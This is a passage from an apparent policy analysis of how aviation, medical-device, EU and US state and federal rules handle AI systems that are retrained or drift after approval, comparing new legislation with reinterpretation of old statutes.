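A shared industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is supposed to prevent that. SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing it, say in a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, that the first edition covers only models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C. They say they are excluding online learning to limit risk. An early draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the target publication date has slipped from June 2026 to December 31, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. A report on reinforcement learning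 is due in June 2027.

The FAA has reservations about the draft's focus on how developers build a model. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions of use. In the FDA's precertification pilot, appraisals of a company's processes could not replace evidence about its products, which supports the FAA's position. Measurements would also be easier to repeat after each retraining. But there are too many possible inputs for measurements to cover them all, which is why aviation came to rely on reviewing the development process.

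### The FAA since the roadmap

The FAA planned to draft two policy papers on AI by the end of 2024 and to publish a paper on specific uses in early 2026, but it set no date for formal advisory circulars. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. They may have already passed the comment stage or not yet reached it. The agency has described the measurements it wants at meetings with industry, and a company can still negotiate its own issue paper.

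In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding frequently used approvals to the Part 25 standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). Lessons from AI projects could eventually become general rules in the same way, once there are enough of them. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said in November that it was also exploring the use of AI to help certify new aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). That would change how the FAA does its work without changing what an applicant has to prove.

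Congress is considering a certification bill, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes measures for air taxis and similar aircraft, but none specific to AI. The bill would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers, with a "stable policy" on subjects that come up often, and to set expected times for each stage. A Senate committee approved the bill on July 22, after an amendment made those times non-binding. The House version was still in committee in August.

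The bill could still matter for AI because the FAA handles AI through issue papers. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning to navigate without GPS, detect obstacles and recognize terrain. If several air taxi makers brought similar obstacle detectors to the FAA, the bill would push the agency to publish a common policy instead of negotiating each one separately. It would not help anyone show that a detector still works after it has learned something new.

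## What do new AI laws say about systems that change?

The aviation bill would adjust how the FAA uses a decades-old statute. The European Union and three US states have instead passed laws specifically for AI, knowing that developers would keep updating it. Under most of these laws, a "substantial" modification triggers duties for the developer, but those duties differ greatly from law to law.

### What Europe counts as a substantial modification

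The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone software for sensitive decisions, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts its own name on it) must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and data quality.

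Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the provider needs a new assessment under Article 43(4) after such a change, even if the current user keeps the modified system.

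The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding, is worded more loosely than the definition. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A retrained hiring program that nobody has tested may fall short on accuracy, so it would need another assessment under the recital. Under the definition, the provider could test the program first, find that it was still accurate enough, and conclude that the change never affected compliance. The recital is closer to the FDA's "could significantly affect" test for cleared devices.

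Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes, so a locked program that its maker retrains every year under a plan should not need a new assessment either.

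Unlike section 515C, the European text expressly mentions continued learning. But the provider has to determine the system's performance in advance, as well as its changes. That would be difficult for a nodule program that adapts separately at 200 hospitals, so the exemption removes a legal obstacle without providing a method for predicting performance.

A new assessment often doesn't involve a regulator. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. For medical devices, the assessor is usually a *notified body*, an organization (often a private company) that a government has authorized to check products.

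The definition may be hard to apply. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced a report on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, presents case studies of a hiring tool, a medical device used with other AI systems, and a general-purpose system that gains the ability to act as an agent.

### Monitoring, and the dates

Drift doesn't change the software, so it can't be a substantial modification. Article 72 of the AI Act covers it separately by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. US device law has no equally general duty. But the Act refers to data that users "may" provide, so a provider might still not get the figures it needs.

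The Act also applies directly to some suppliers. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must give technical information to firms that build on it and keep that information up to date. (Some open-source models are exempt.) The FDA can only invite such suppliers to file information. However, a supplier could keep its documents accurate without giving advance notice of an update, so a firm could still learn of the update on the day it happens.

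Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which were in force by late July 2026. The rules now start to apply on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

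A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A company that released a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the Act's high-risk duties for years by not significantly changing the tool's design. This spares companies from redoing old work, but it also rewards them for not improving their products. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same.

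### Device reform in Europe and Britain

Under European device law, the notified body must approve a change to an approved higher-risk device if the change could affect safety or performance. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform that law includes predetermined change control plans much like the FDA's.

The Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, which already includes aviation. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and Article 43(4) is not one of them. If the EU adopted both changes, the rules on updating an AI device would come mainly from device law. Makers would not have to apply two tests to one retraining. Critics could fairly object that requirements written specifically for AI would also stop applying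 to devices, unless the Commission added equivalent ones to device law.

The UK is outside the AI Act, and its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), still works under regulations from 2002. In 2023 the MHRA joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change control plans. The principles, which are not legally binding, recommend limiting a plan to specific changes and supporting it with evidence. Since June 2025, regulations have required manufacturers to monitor devices more closely once they are in use in Great Britain.

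The MHRA is also working on the missing methods. In its AI Airlock programme, the regulator and companies test solutions to regulatory problems together. One early participant was building a service to detect when hospitals' AI tools start to perform worse. In September 2025 the agency launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

### Three states, one undefined word

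American legislators have concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although the Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

These laws mainly address catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The dangers include a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

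California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York copied this requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists some of the report's contents, including the release date, languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois has the same trigger, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

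The developer may publish the report when it releases the model, and no official has to approve the model. An update is therefore subject to public scrutiny more than to regulatory review.

The statutes also do not specify how large a modification must be. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law does not define "substantial." According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. California has the same rule. Developers therefore largely set their own thresholds, though anyone can read and criticize them.

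Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January and gains three percentage points with each monthly update, reaching 53% by December. If the developer's framework requires a new report only when an update gains ten points over the previous release, none of the eleven updates requires one. The developer could instead compare each version with the last one it reported on, much as device makers must do with the last cleared version, but the state laws do not require this.

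One argument for leaving the word open is that a number chosen in 2025, such as a percentage of extra training, could have been useless by 2026. New York could define the word later, because a new office in its financial services department may write rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

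### Duties that continue between updates

Large developers also have duties that don't depend on a new version. They must follow their published frameworks and review them at least once a year. A developer could weaken its framework's threshold for "substantial", but it has 30 days after any material change to publish the new framework and justify the change.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. Large developers in California must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a lot for systems that change, since a developer may use a new version internally for months before releasing it.

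Illinois adds annual independent audits. The auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They could therefore catch a developer that ignored its ten-point threshold, but they would not necessarily object that the threshold was too high. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

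### When somebody else modifies the model

California counts the computing power used in later training towards its frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An update can therefore bring a model under the law for the first time. For example, the law does not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but it does apply if the developer later trains the model with another 1.5 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶.

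The laws do much less about changes by other companies. New York's definition leaves out firms that only use or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition covers a company only if it has used, or intends to use, the required computing power itself. A small firm that downloads an open frontier model and cheaply trains it to ignore safety instructions would probably not have to publish a report.

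New York's governor anticipated that outside parties might modify a model. In that case, the original developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but it leaves the state with less information about changes that nobody had to disclose. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

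### The federal proposals

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals for frontier AI in 2026, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

**The FRONTIER Act** has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed a July version with independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That version was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would not override stronger state laws. The revised version would rely on independent verification organizations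 to evaluate models and contains no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A developer's own retraining is authorized, so it would become an incident only if something else went wrong, such as a loss of control. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous update before anyone was hurt, provided the developer noticed the danger.

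**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system in which independent organizations evaluate advanced models and developers need approval before releasing them. It is the closest of the three to device or aircraft law, and frequent updates would pose the same difficulty. If only new models needed approval, a developer could get a licence for a modest model and then improve it in stages. A workable licence would need a definition of a new version, and probably something like a change control plan. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office earlier in the year, defines a related term, "material modification".

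**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Of the three proposals, it most clearly gives officials continuing access. Examiners similarly work year-round at the largest banks, but they do not test each model before the bank uses it.

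The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. No device, drug, finance or aviation regulator has used its powers to limit how fast a product may improve. Such a limit would directly address the small-steps problem, because many small gains would add up to a large annual one. But officials would need a reliable way to measure capability.

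Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the AI safety bill she outlined with Maloy and Beyer is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. But a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so a shorter deadline might result in poor standards.

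The table compares the four laws with the three proposals.

| Law or proposal | What brings a version under scrutiny | Continuing duties | How officials get information | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Lifetime monitoring; incident reports | Documents, data and, as a last resort, source code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; recall |
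| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Annual framework review; incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Similar, with 72-hour incident reports | Incident reports to a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Annual framework review; audits from 2028 | Incident reports; independent audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
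| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, without binding safety standards | Incident reports and ongoing assessments in the July version | Independent verification organizations | Blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Release, which needs approval | Depend on the terms of approval | Independent verification organizations | Refusing or blocking release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Government safety standards; incident reports | Evaluators inside companies | Blocking release; civil penalties; liability |

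### One model, new tools and more training

Suppose a large developer releases a model in March 2028, after training it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In September it gives the model a web browser, a payment tool and the ability to run code. It also uses another 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the model to plan long tasks. The model can now rent a server itself, whereas in March it could only explain how to do so.

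The state laws require a new report if this counts as a substantial modification under the developer's framework. The extra training is only 2% of the original amount, so it would probably not count under a framework based on computing power, but it probably would under one based on what the model can do.

If the developer had added the tools without further training, it could argue that it had modified only the software around the model, not the model itself. A court might accept this argument, because the statutes require a report for a modified model. It would still be a poor reason not to report, since a payment tool may change the risks more than a month of training does.

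In Europe, rules for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of one model's life cycle, so the developer must keep its risk assessment and documents up to date but needs no new approval. The extra training here used 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a different company had done it, that company would generally not count as a provider, because the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original computing power, which here is 10²⁶ operations.

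Suppose another firm has built a hiring product on the model, and the September version begins looking up applicants online. The AI Act would treat that firm as the provider of a high-risk system. If the firm had not planned for the change, and the searches affected accuracy or human oversight, it would have to reassess the product before offering the new version, though it could do the assessment itself. The model's developer would have to give the firm up-to-date documentation, but unless their contract said otherwise, the firm might have no right to keep the March version while it tested the new one.

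Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be inside the developer's offices and could test the September version before its release. Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval if the update counted as the release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would give outside evaluators a role but would not set a binding federal standard for the new version. Officials could still block the update if they found it dangerous, but that would depend largely on whether anyone told them the model could now use a browser and make payments.

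## Does new legislation or reinterpretation preserve oversight better?

California and New York imposed duties on AI developers by passing laws about AI. Federal regulators of medical devices, drugs and aircraft have mostly applied existing statutes to AI through regulations, guidance and decisions on individual products. Supporters of this reinterpretation think agencies have to work with the statutes they have because Congress rarely gives them new ones. Critics reply that a single lawsuit or election can take away a power that Congress never clearly gave an agency.

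### The case for using old statutes

An 1899 law on rivers and harbours banned dumping refuse into navigable waters where it might obstruct shipping. In December 1970 President Nixon used it to set up a permit programme for water pollution, saying its potential for that purpose had "only recently been recognized". Two years later Congress replaced the programme with a purpose-built one in the Clean Water Act. The law professor Michael Herz describes this in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, while discussing Jody Freeman and David Spence's defence of using old laws for new problems.

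In *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), Freeman and Spence argue that Congress has become too polarized to update regulatory laws when technology changes, so agencies have to apply old statutes to problems that nobody foresaw. Their main examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's use of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases and the federal energy regulator's efforts to modernize electricity policy. They find that agencies consider how the courts, the president and Congress will react, and sometimes shrink their own jurisdiction on purpose rather than take as much power as they can.

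Freeman and Spence also answer the charge that this is undemocratic. They argue that a deadlocked Congress often can't act, and can't move towards the political centre when it does, so an agency may have the better claim to democratic legitimacy. Herz calls their argument a theory of the second-best, since everyone would presumably prefer a Congress that behaved as it did in 1972.

Court decisions since then have undercut part of the argument. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, thought judges would sympathize with new readings of old laws where Congress had shown it could not legislate. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court instead treated Congress's refusals to act as weighing against the agency. That case concerned climate rules under the Clean Air Act, one of Freeman and Spence's two examples. Gridlock still explains why agencies reinterpret statutes,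 but it no longer helps them much in court.

The argument is stronger for medical AI, where the FDA usually decides on products it has regulated for decades. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) recommends that the agency use its existing frameworks for AI, possibly with third-party reviews.

### The case for asking Congress

Steve Silverman, who once ran the compliance office in the FDA's device centre, thinks precertification was a good idea that needed a statute. In *Digital Health Precertification*, he blames the agency for involving device makers, technology companies and patient groups but not Congress, the only body that could grant the missing power. He overstates this when he writes that Congress didn't know about the pilot, since he also cites a 2018 letter in which three senators questioned it. He wants the FDA to consult lawmakers while it is still designing a programme, when their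 objections can change the result.

Bakul Patel, who developed precertification at the FDA and now works for Google, has also lost confidence in the existing framework. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that he and David Blumenthal of Harvard consider device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in clinical practice. They proposed oversight modelled on how clinicians train and qualify, with supervised practice and regular reassessment.

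Five months later the FDA floated a similar approach to evaluating generative AI under device law, which suggests that much of the testing needs no new statute. But regular reassessment has little force unless the regulator can withdraw permission from a system that fails, and current law makes it hard for the FDA to undo a clearance.

### Regulatory Legos

Jeffrey Shuren, the longtime head of the FDA's device centre, wanted Congress to settle the problem once instead of repeatedly. At a conference in September 2019, he proposed "regulatory Legos" (McCarty, 2019, *Shuren cites need for flexibility, says regulatory Legos the prescription*). Congress would give the FDA a set of legal building blocks, which the agency would combine into a pathway suited to each new technology.

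Shuren pointed to the pandemic, when emergency powers let the FDA adapt its requirements quickly. He told a 2022 webinar that the new pathways would be voluntary and would keep the ordinary standard of reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness (RAPS's *Shuren*). Companies could still file a traditional 510(k). Two years later he was still making the case, calling the 1976 law "not fit for purpose" for many modern technologies (Al-Faruque 2024, *Shuren*). He added that regulators would have to do much of the oversight of AI after sale.

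With such powers, the FDA might let the maker of the lung-nodule program start selling it after a smaller study, provided the maker tested it every quarter on newly labelled scans and stopped sales if sensitivity fell below 87%. Present law doesn't let the FDA waive the substantial equivalence requirement for 510(k) applicants who agree to better monitoring.

The next head of the device centre could use the same powers to accept the smaller study and ask only for a yearly report. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer who thought precertification unlawful, objects to the idea for essentially this reason. In an interview that Epstein Becker Green reproduces, he said it amounted to asking for "unbridled power" and that it scared him. He also suspected the FDA of wanting more performance data partly to embarrass companies into changing.

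Shuren's two safeguards partly address this. A fixed standard limits what the agency may approve, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Making the pathway voluntary protects companies but not patients, who don't choose which pathway a device takes. The Constitution also requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts apply that test leniently, and the device standard would very probably pass it.

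Congress has already taken a more cautious approach with drug manufacturing. Section 506A lets the FDA decide which manufacturing changes need its approval, but the agency can't waive a company's duty to validate every change. A device law could likewise let the FDA design new pathways but not waive a required test of every new version on recent data. Thompson might still dislike such a law, but it would limit the agency's discretion.

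### Gottlieb, Miller and the 1976 law

Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner who promoted precertification, has argued for both routes. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, criticized the agency's reading of the 2016 software exclusions. He wanted it to return to an older interpretation that would exempt more decision-support software, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported. The FDA moved in that direction eleven months later. (Gottlieb was then a partner at a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, so he had a financial interest in the rules.)

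RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants Congress to write a new statute for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. It would set up a specific framework so that these models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

Treating these models separately makes practical sense. A hospital that builds its own nodule program also holds the scans, later diagnoses and treatment records, so it can check for drift in a way that a company selling to 200 hospitals can't. Deciding where the category ends would be hard. If a hospital shared the program with an affiliated clinic that has older scanners and no data scientists, the argument for lighter treatment would be much weaker.

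Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have proposed similar local oversight, based on the federal programme for clinical laboratories. That programme combines local expertise requirements, performance checks and outside review, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The 1988 law behind it covers laboratories, so extending it to AI models would probably take an act of Congress.

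In KFF's podcast episode *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), Brian Miller discusses the wider mismatch that arises when the FDA applies its 1976 framework to a technology that learns and changes. Miller, a hospital doctor at Johns Hopkins University and former FDA official, leads a research group on market-driven approaches to FDA regulation.

RealClearHealth's commentary *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) makes a similar complaint, saying that treating AI as just another device made sense when algorithms were narrow and static. According to the commentary, the FDA had authorized only one of 26 digital pathology products available in Europe and Britain, and a chest X-ray program from Harrison.ai could report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States.

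These figures are better evidence of slow or narrow first authorizations than of trouble with updates. They also don't show which side's standard is right, since some of the products sold in Europe may have weak evidence behind them, and some companies may never have applied to the FDA. A critic who accepts the figures could want Congress to rewrite the law, or only want the FDA to use its existing discretion more generously.

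### Survival in court

How well new legislation or reinterpretation preserves oversight depends on whether the agency's power survives in court, whether it survives a change of administration, how soon it takes effect, which kinds of changes to AI systems it covers, and whether it gets the agency the information it needs.

An express grant of authority is usually safer in court than authority inferred from old statutory language. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to defend a change control plan for a cleared device by citing section 515C. But the SEC lost in court over its rules for private fund advisers even though they relied partly on a provision that was only 13 years old, because the judges read a few broad words in light of the section around them. The FAA's much older power to regulate whatever practices it finds necessary for aviation safety is probably more secure.

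A statute's wording matters more than its age. A new AI law requiring the FDA to "address" changing software might be weaker in court than the existing provision on reports that the agency may "reasonably require".

### Survival of an election

New officials can withdraw guidance quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 documents on one day in May 2025. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software, and *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) responded by calling for more safety research. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) warns that federal regulators are about to weaken transparency rules for clinical AI. It notes that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had authorized by the end of 2025.

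Regulations last longer, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment to repeal them. Statutes last longest, but only if Congress imposes a duty. After the bureau's withdrawals, lenders still have to explain refusals, and rejected applicants can sue lenders that don't. Under Section 515C, by contrast, the FDA "may" approve a plan, so an administration that disliked such plans could approve very few. Two of the bank regulators narrowed their definition of an unsafe practice in 2026 without a change to the statute.

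The purpose of a law built from regulatory Legos is to let officials change the requirements, so it would do badly on this test unless it included some fixed duties.

### Speed

Judging by two examples, reinterpretation is much faster than new legislation. The FDA authorized its first device with a change control plan almost three years before Congress provided for such plans in law. The regulator of credit unions still lacks the power over suppliers that the Government Accountability Office recommended Congress grant it in 2015.

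Reinterpreting an existing statute can waste years. The FDA's precertification pilot ran for more than five years and ended without a new pathway, and the CFTC spent almost as long on its proposed trading rules before dropping them. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, but regulators should not plan on a disaster to speed up legislation. It makes more sense to use the existing statute for what it clearly covers and ask Congress early for authority over the rest.

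### The five kinds of change

For most kinds of change, the agencies already have a good part of the power they need.

| Kind of change | What existing statutes allow | What Congress could usefully add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned update | Advance authorization of device changes, with express backing since 2022 | Regular reports on updates made under a plan |
| Unplanned update | A new review of significant changes to devices and aircraft | Little |
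| Learning in use | Limits on what a system may change, and tests of the results | Money for research into testing methods |
| Supplier change | Duties on the company that sells the product; examination of some suppliers to banks | A duty on model suppliers to give notice and keep old versions running for a time |
| Drift | Monitoring and reports, if the agency requires them | A general duty to monitor, with access to users' data |

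The case for legislation is strongest when a supplier changes a model used in a medical device. The FDA could spend years arguing that a general-purpose model is a component of a medical device, and might lose. Congress could settle the point by requiring any company that knowingly supplies a model for use in medical devices to warn its customers before replacing it.

Drift is more complicated. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that review before sale is not enough for AI devices whose unpredictable behaviour emerges only after deployment. One of its two proposed remedies is to revalidate devices periodically on existing test data. The FDA could probably require this by regulation, and it would be cheap. Revalidation would catch many changes made by suppliers but miss drift, because old test data don't include the new patients or scanners that cause it.

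To find drift, someone has to test the program on recent cases. Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, told Congress that evaluation should focus on how well a product predicts outcomes in representative data that is new to it. He thought this would let the FDA streamline its processes and help smaller companies. But this testing requires a steady supply of new data, most of which belongs to hospitals that have no duty to share it with device makers.

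### Access to information

Legislation has its clearest advantage over reinterpretation in giving regulators the power to obtain information from companies. In 1962 Congress authorized bank regulators to examine some suppliers, and in 2020 it required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about flight-control systems. The FDA has no equivalent power over the companies behind foundation models, and has proposed a confidential file that they may submit voluntarily.

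The agencies could still do more with the powers they have. The FDA hasn't used its reporting authority to require makers of AI devices to submit accuracy figures routinely, and no court has said that it can't. If the FDA did so by regulation, Congress would learn a lot about what information is missing. Otherwise, lawmakers would have to guess which new powers the agency needs.

### When a new statute leaves an agency weaker

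Congress can take powers away from an agency as well as grant them. In 2016, it removed several kinds of medical software from the FDA's authority through section 520(o). An agency that asks for a new law can't control which amendments come with it. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Lawmakers put a ten-year moratorium in one large bill and similar language in a defence bill, then removed both before the bills passed.

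A court can also infer from a new law that an agency lacks any power the law leaves out. In the laboratory tests case, the judge treated the separate law on laboratories as evidence that Congress had not put the tests under device law. Gottlieb's framework could have the same effect. If Congress wrote a statute for models built in academic medical centres, a community hospital might argue that lawmakers had considered hospital AI and chosen to regulate only academic models. A commercial developer working with a university could also claim the lighter rules.

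Congress can reduce this risk with a *savings clause*, a sentence stating that nothing in the new law limits the agency's existing authority. The clause makes it much harder to argue from silence, but it doesn't give the agency any authority it lacked before.

A statute could still fix a technical approach that later becomes a poor one. The 510(k) comparison with an earlier device is an example. Shuren described an applicant whose evidence might be scientifically sound but didn't follow the analysis that a 510(k) requires, and said that "from a legal standpoint" the FDA could not accept it. A law that named today's accuracy measures or kinds of model could cause the same problem in ten years. This risk is the best argument for delegating the details, and it supports section 506A's combination of a fixed duty and adjustable categories better than Legos without a minimum requirement.

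### The 2027 user fee law

Most bills never reach a vote, so lawmakers often attach smaller measures to a bill that Congress can't easily let fail. The next such bill for medical devices is the renewal of the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA), which let the FDA charge companies fees to fund reviews of their applications. The current authority expires on September 30, 2027 (FDA, 2026). The parallel law on drug fees expires the same day (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026).

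The FDA and the device industry first negotiate a *commitment letter*, in which the agency promises faster or better reviews in return for the fees. MedTech Dive reports that the agency must send the final letter to Congress by January 15. The July draft covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. According to Brossi, Werner and Klock (2026), it includes commitments on AI-enabled technology and more support for evidence from real-world use.

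During the negotiations, the FDA said that digital health submissions were becoming more complex and cited change control plans and products in development that use generative and agentic AI. It asked for sustained expert support, more clarity and predictability, and modernized reviews. Better staffing could shorten the wait for a decision on a plan, which might persuade more makers to file one. But a commitment letter can't amend the device statute, so any new power over model suppliers or hospital data would have to be in the bill.

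Neither side in the negotiation has shown much interest in larger reform. Minutes of an early meeting record that the FDA "does not believe major reforms are needed" in this round, though it was discussing the fee programme, not its authority over AI. At a public meeting in August, industry leaders broadly supported the draft, while patient groups asked for more emphasis on safety after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

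The last renewal, in 2022, shows how unpredictable these bills are. Shuren had hinted that he might seek his flexible powers in that deal, but the commitment letter left them out. Congress also dropped a reform of diagnostic tests from the package. Medtech Insight's *Shuren* reports that FDA officials said the omission might push them to act without waiting for lawmakers. The agency later wrote the rule on laboratory tests that a court struck down in 2025. Yet Congress passed section 515C in a spending bill in December 2022, months after the renewal.

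Section 515C was narrow, relieved companies of a burden and confirmed something the FDA was already doing, which probably helped it pass. A duty on suppliers to announce model updates would be about as short, and device makers would have reason to support it, though the companies that own the models might not. A general grant of flexible powers would face the objections that Thompson raised, and it would be part of a bill that has to pass by a fixed date.
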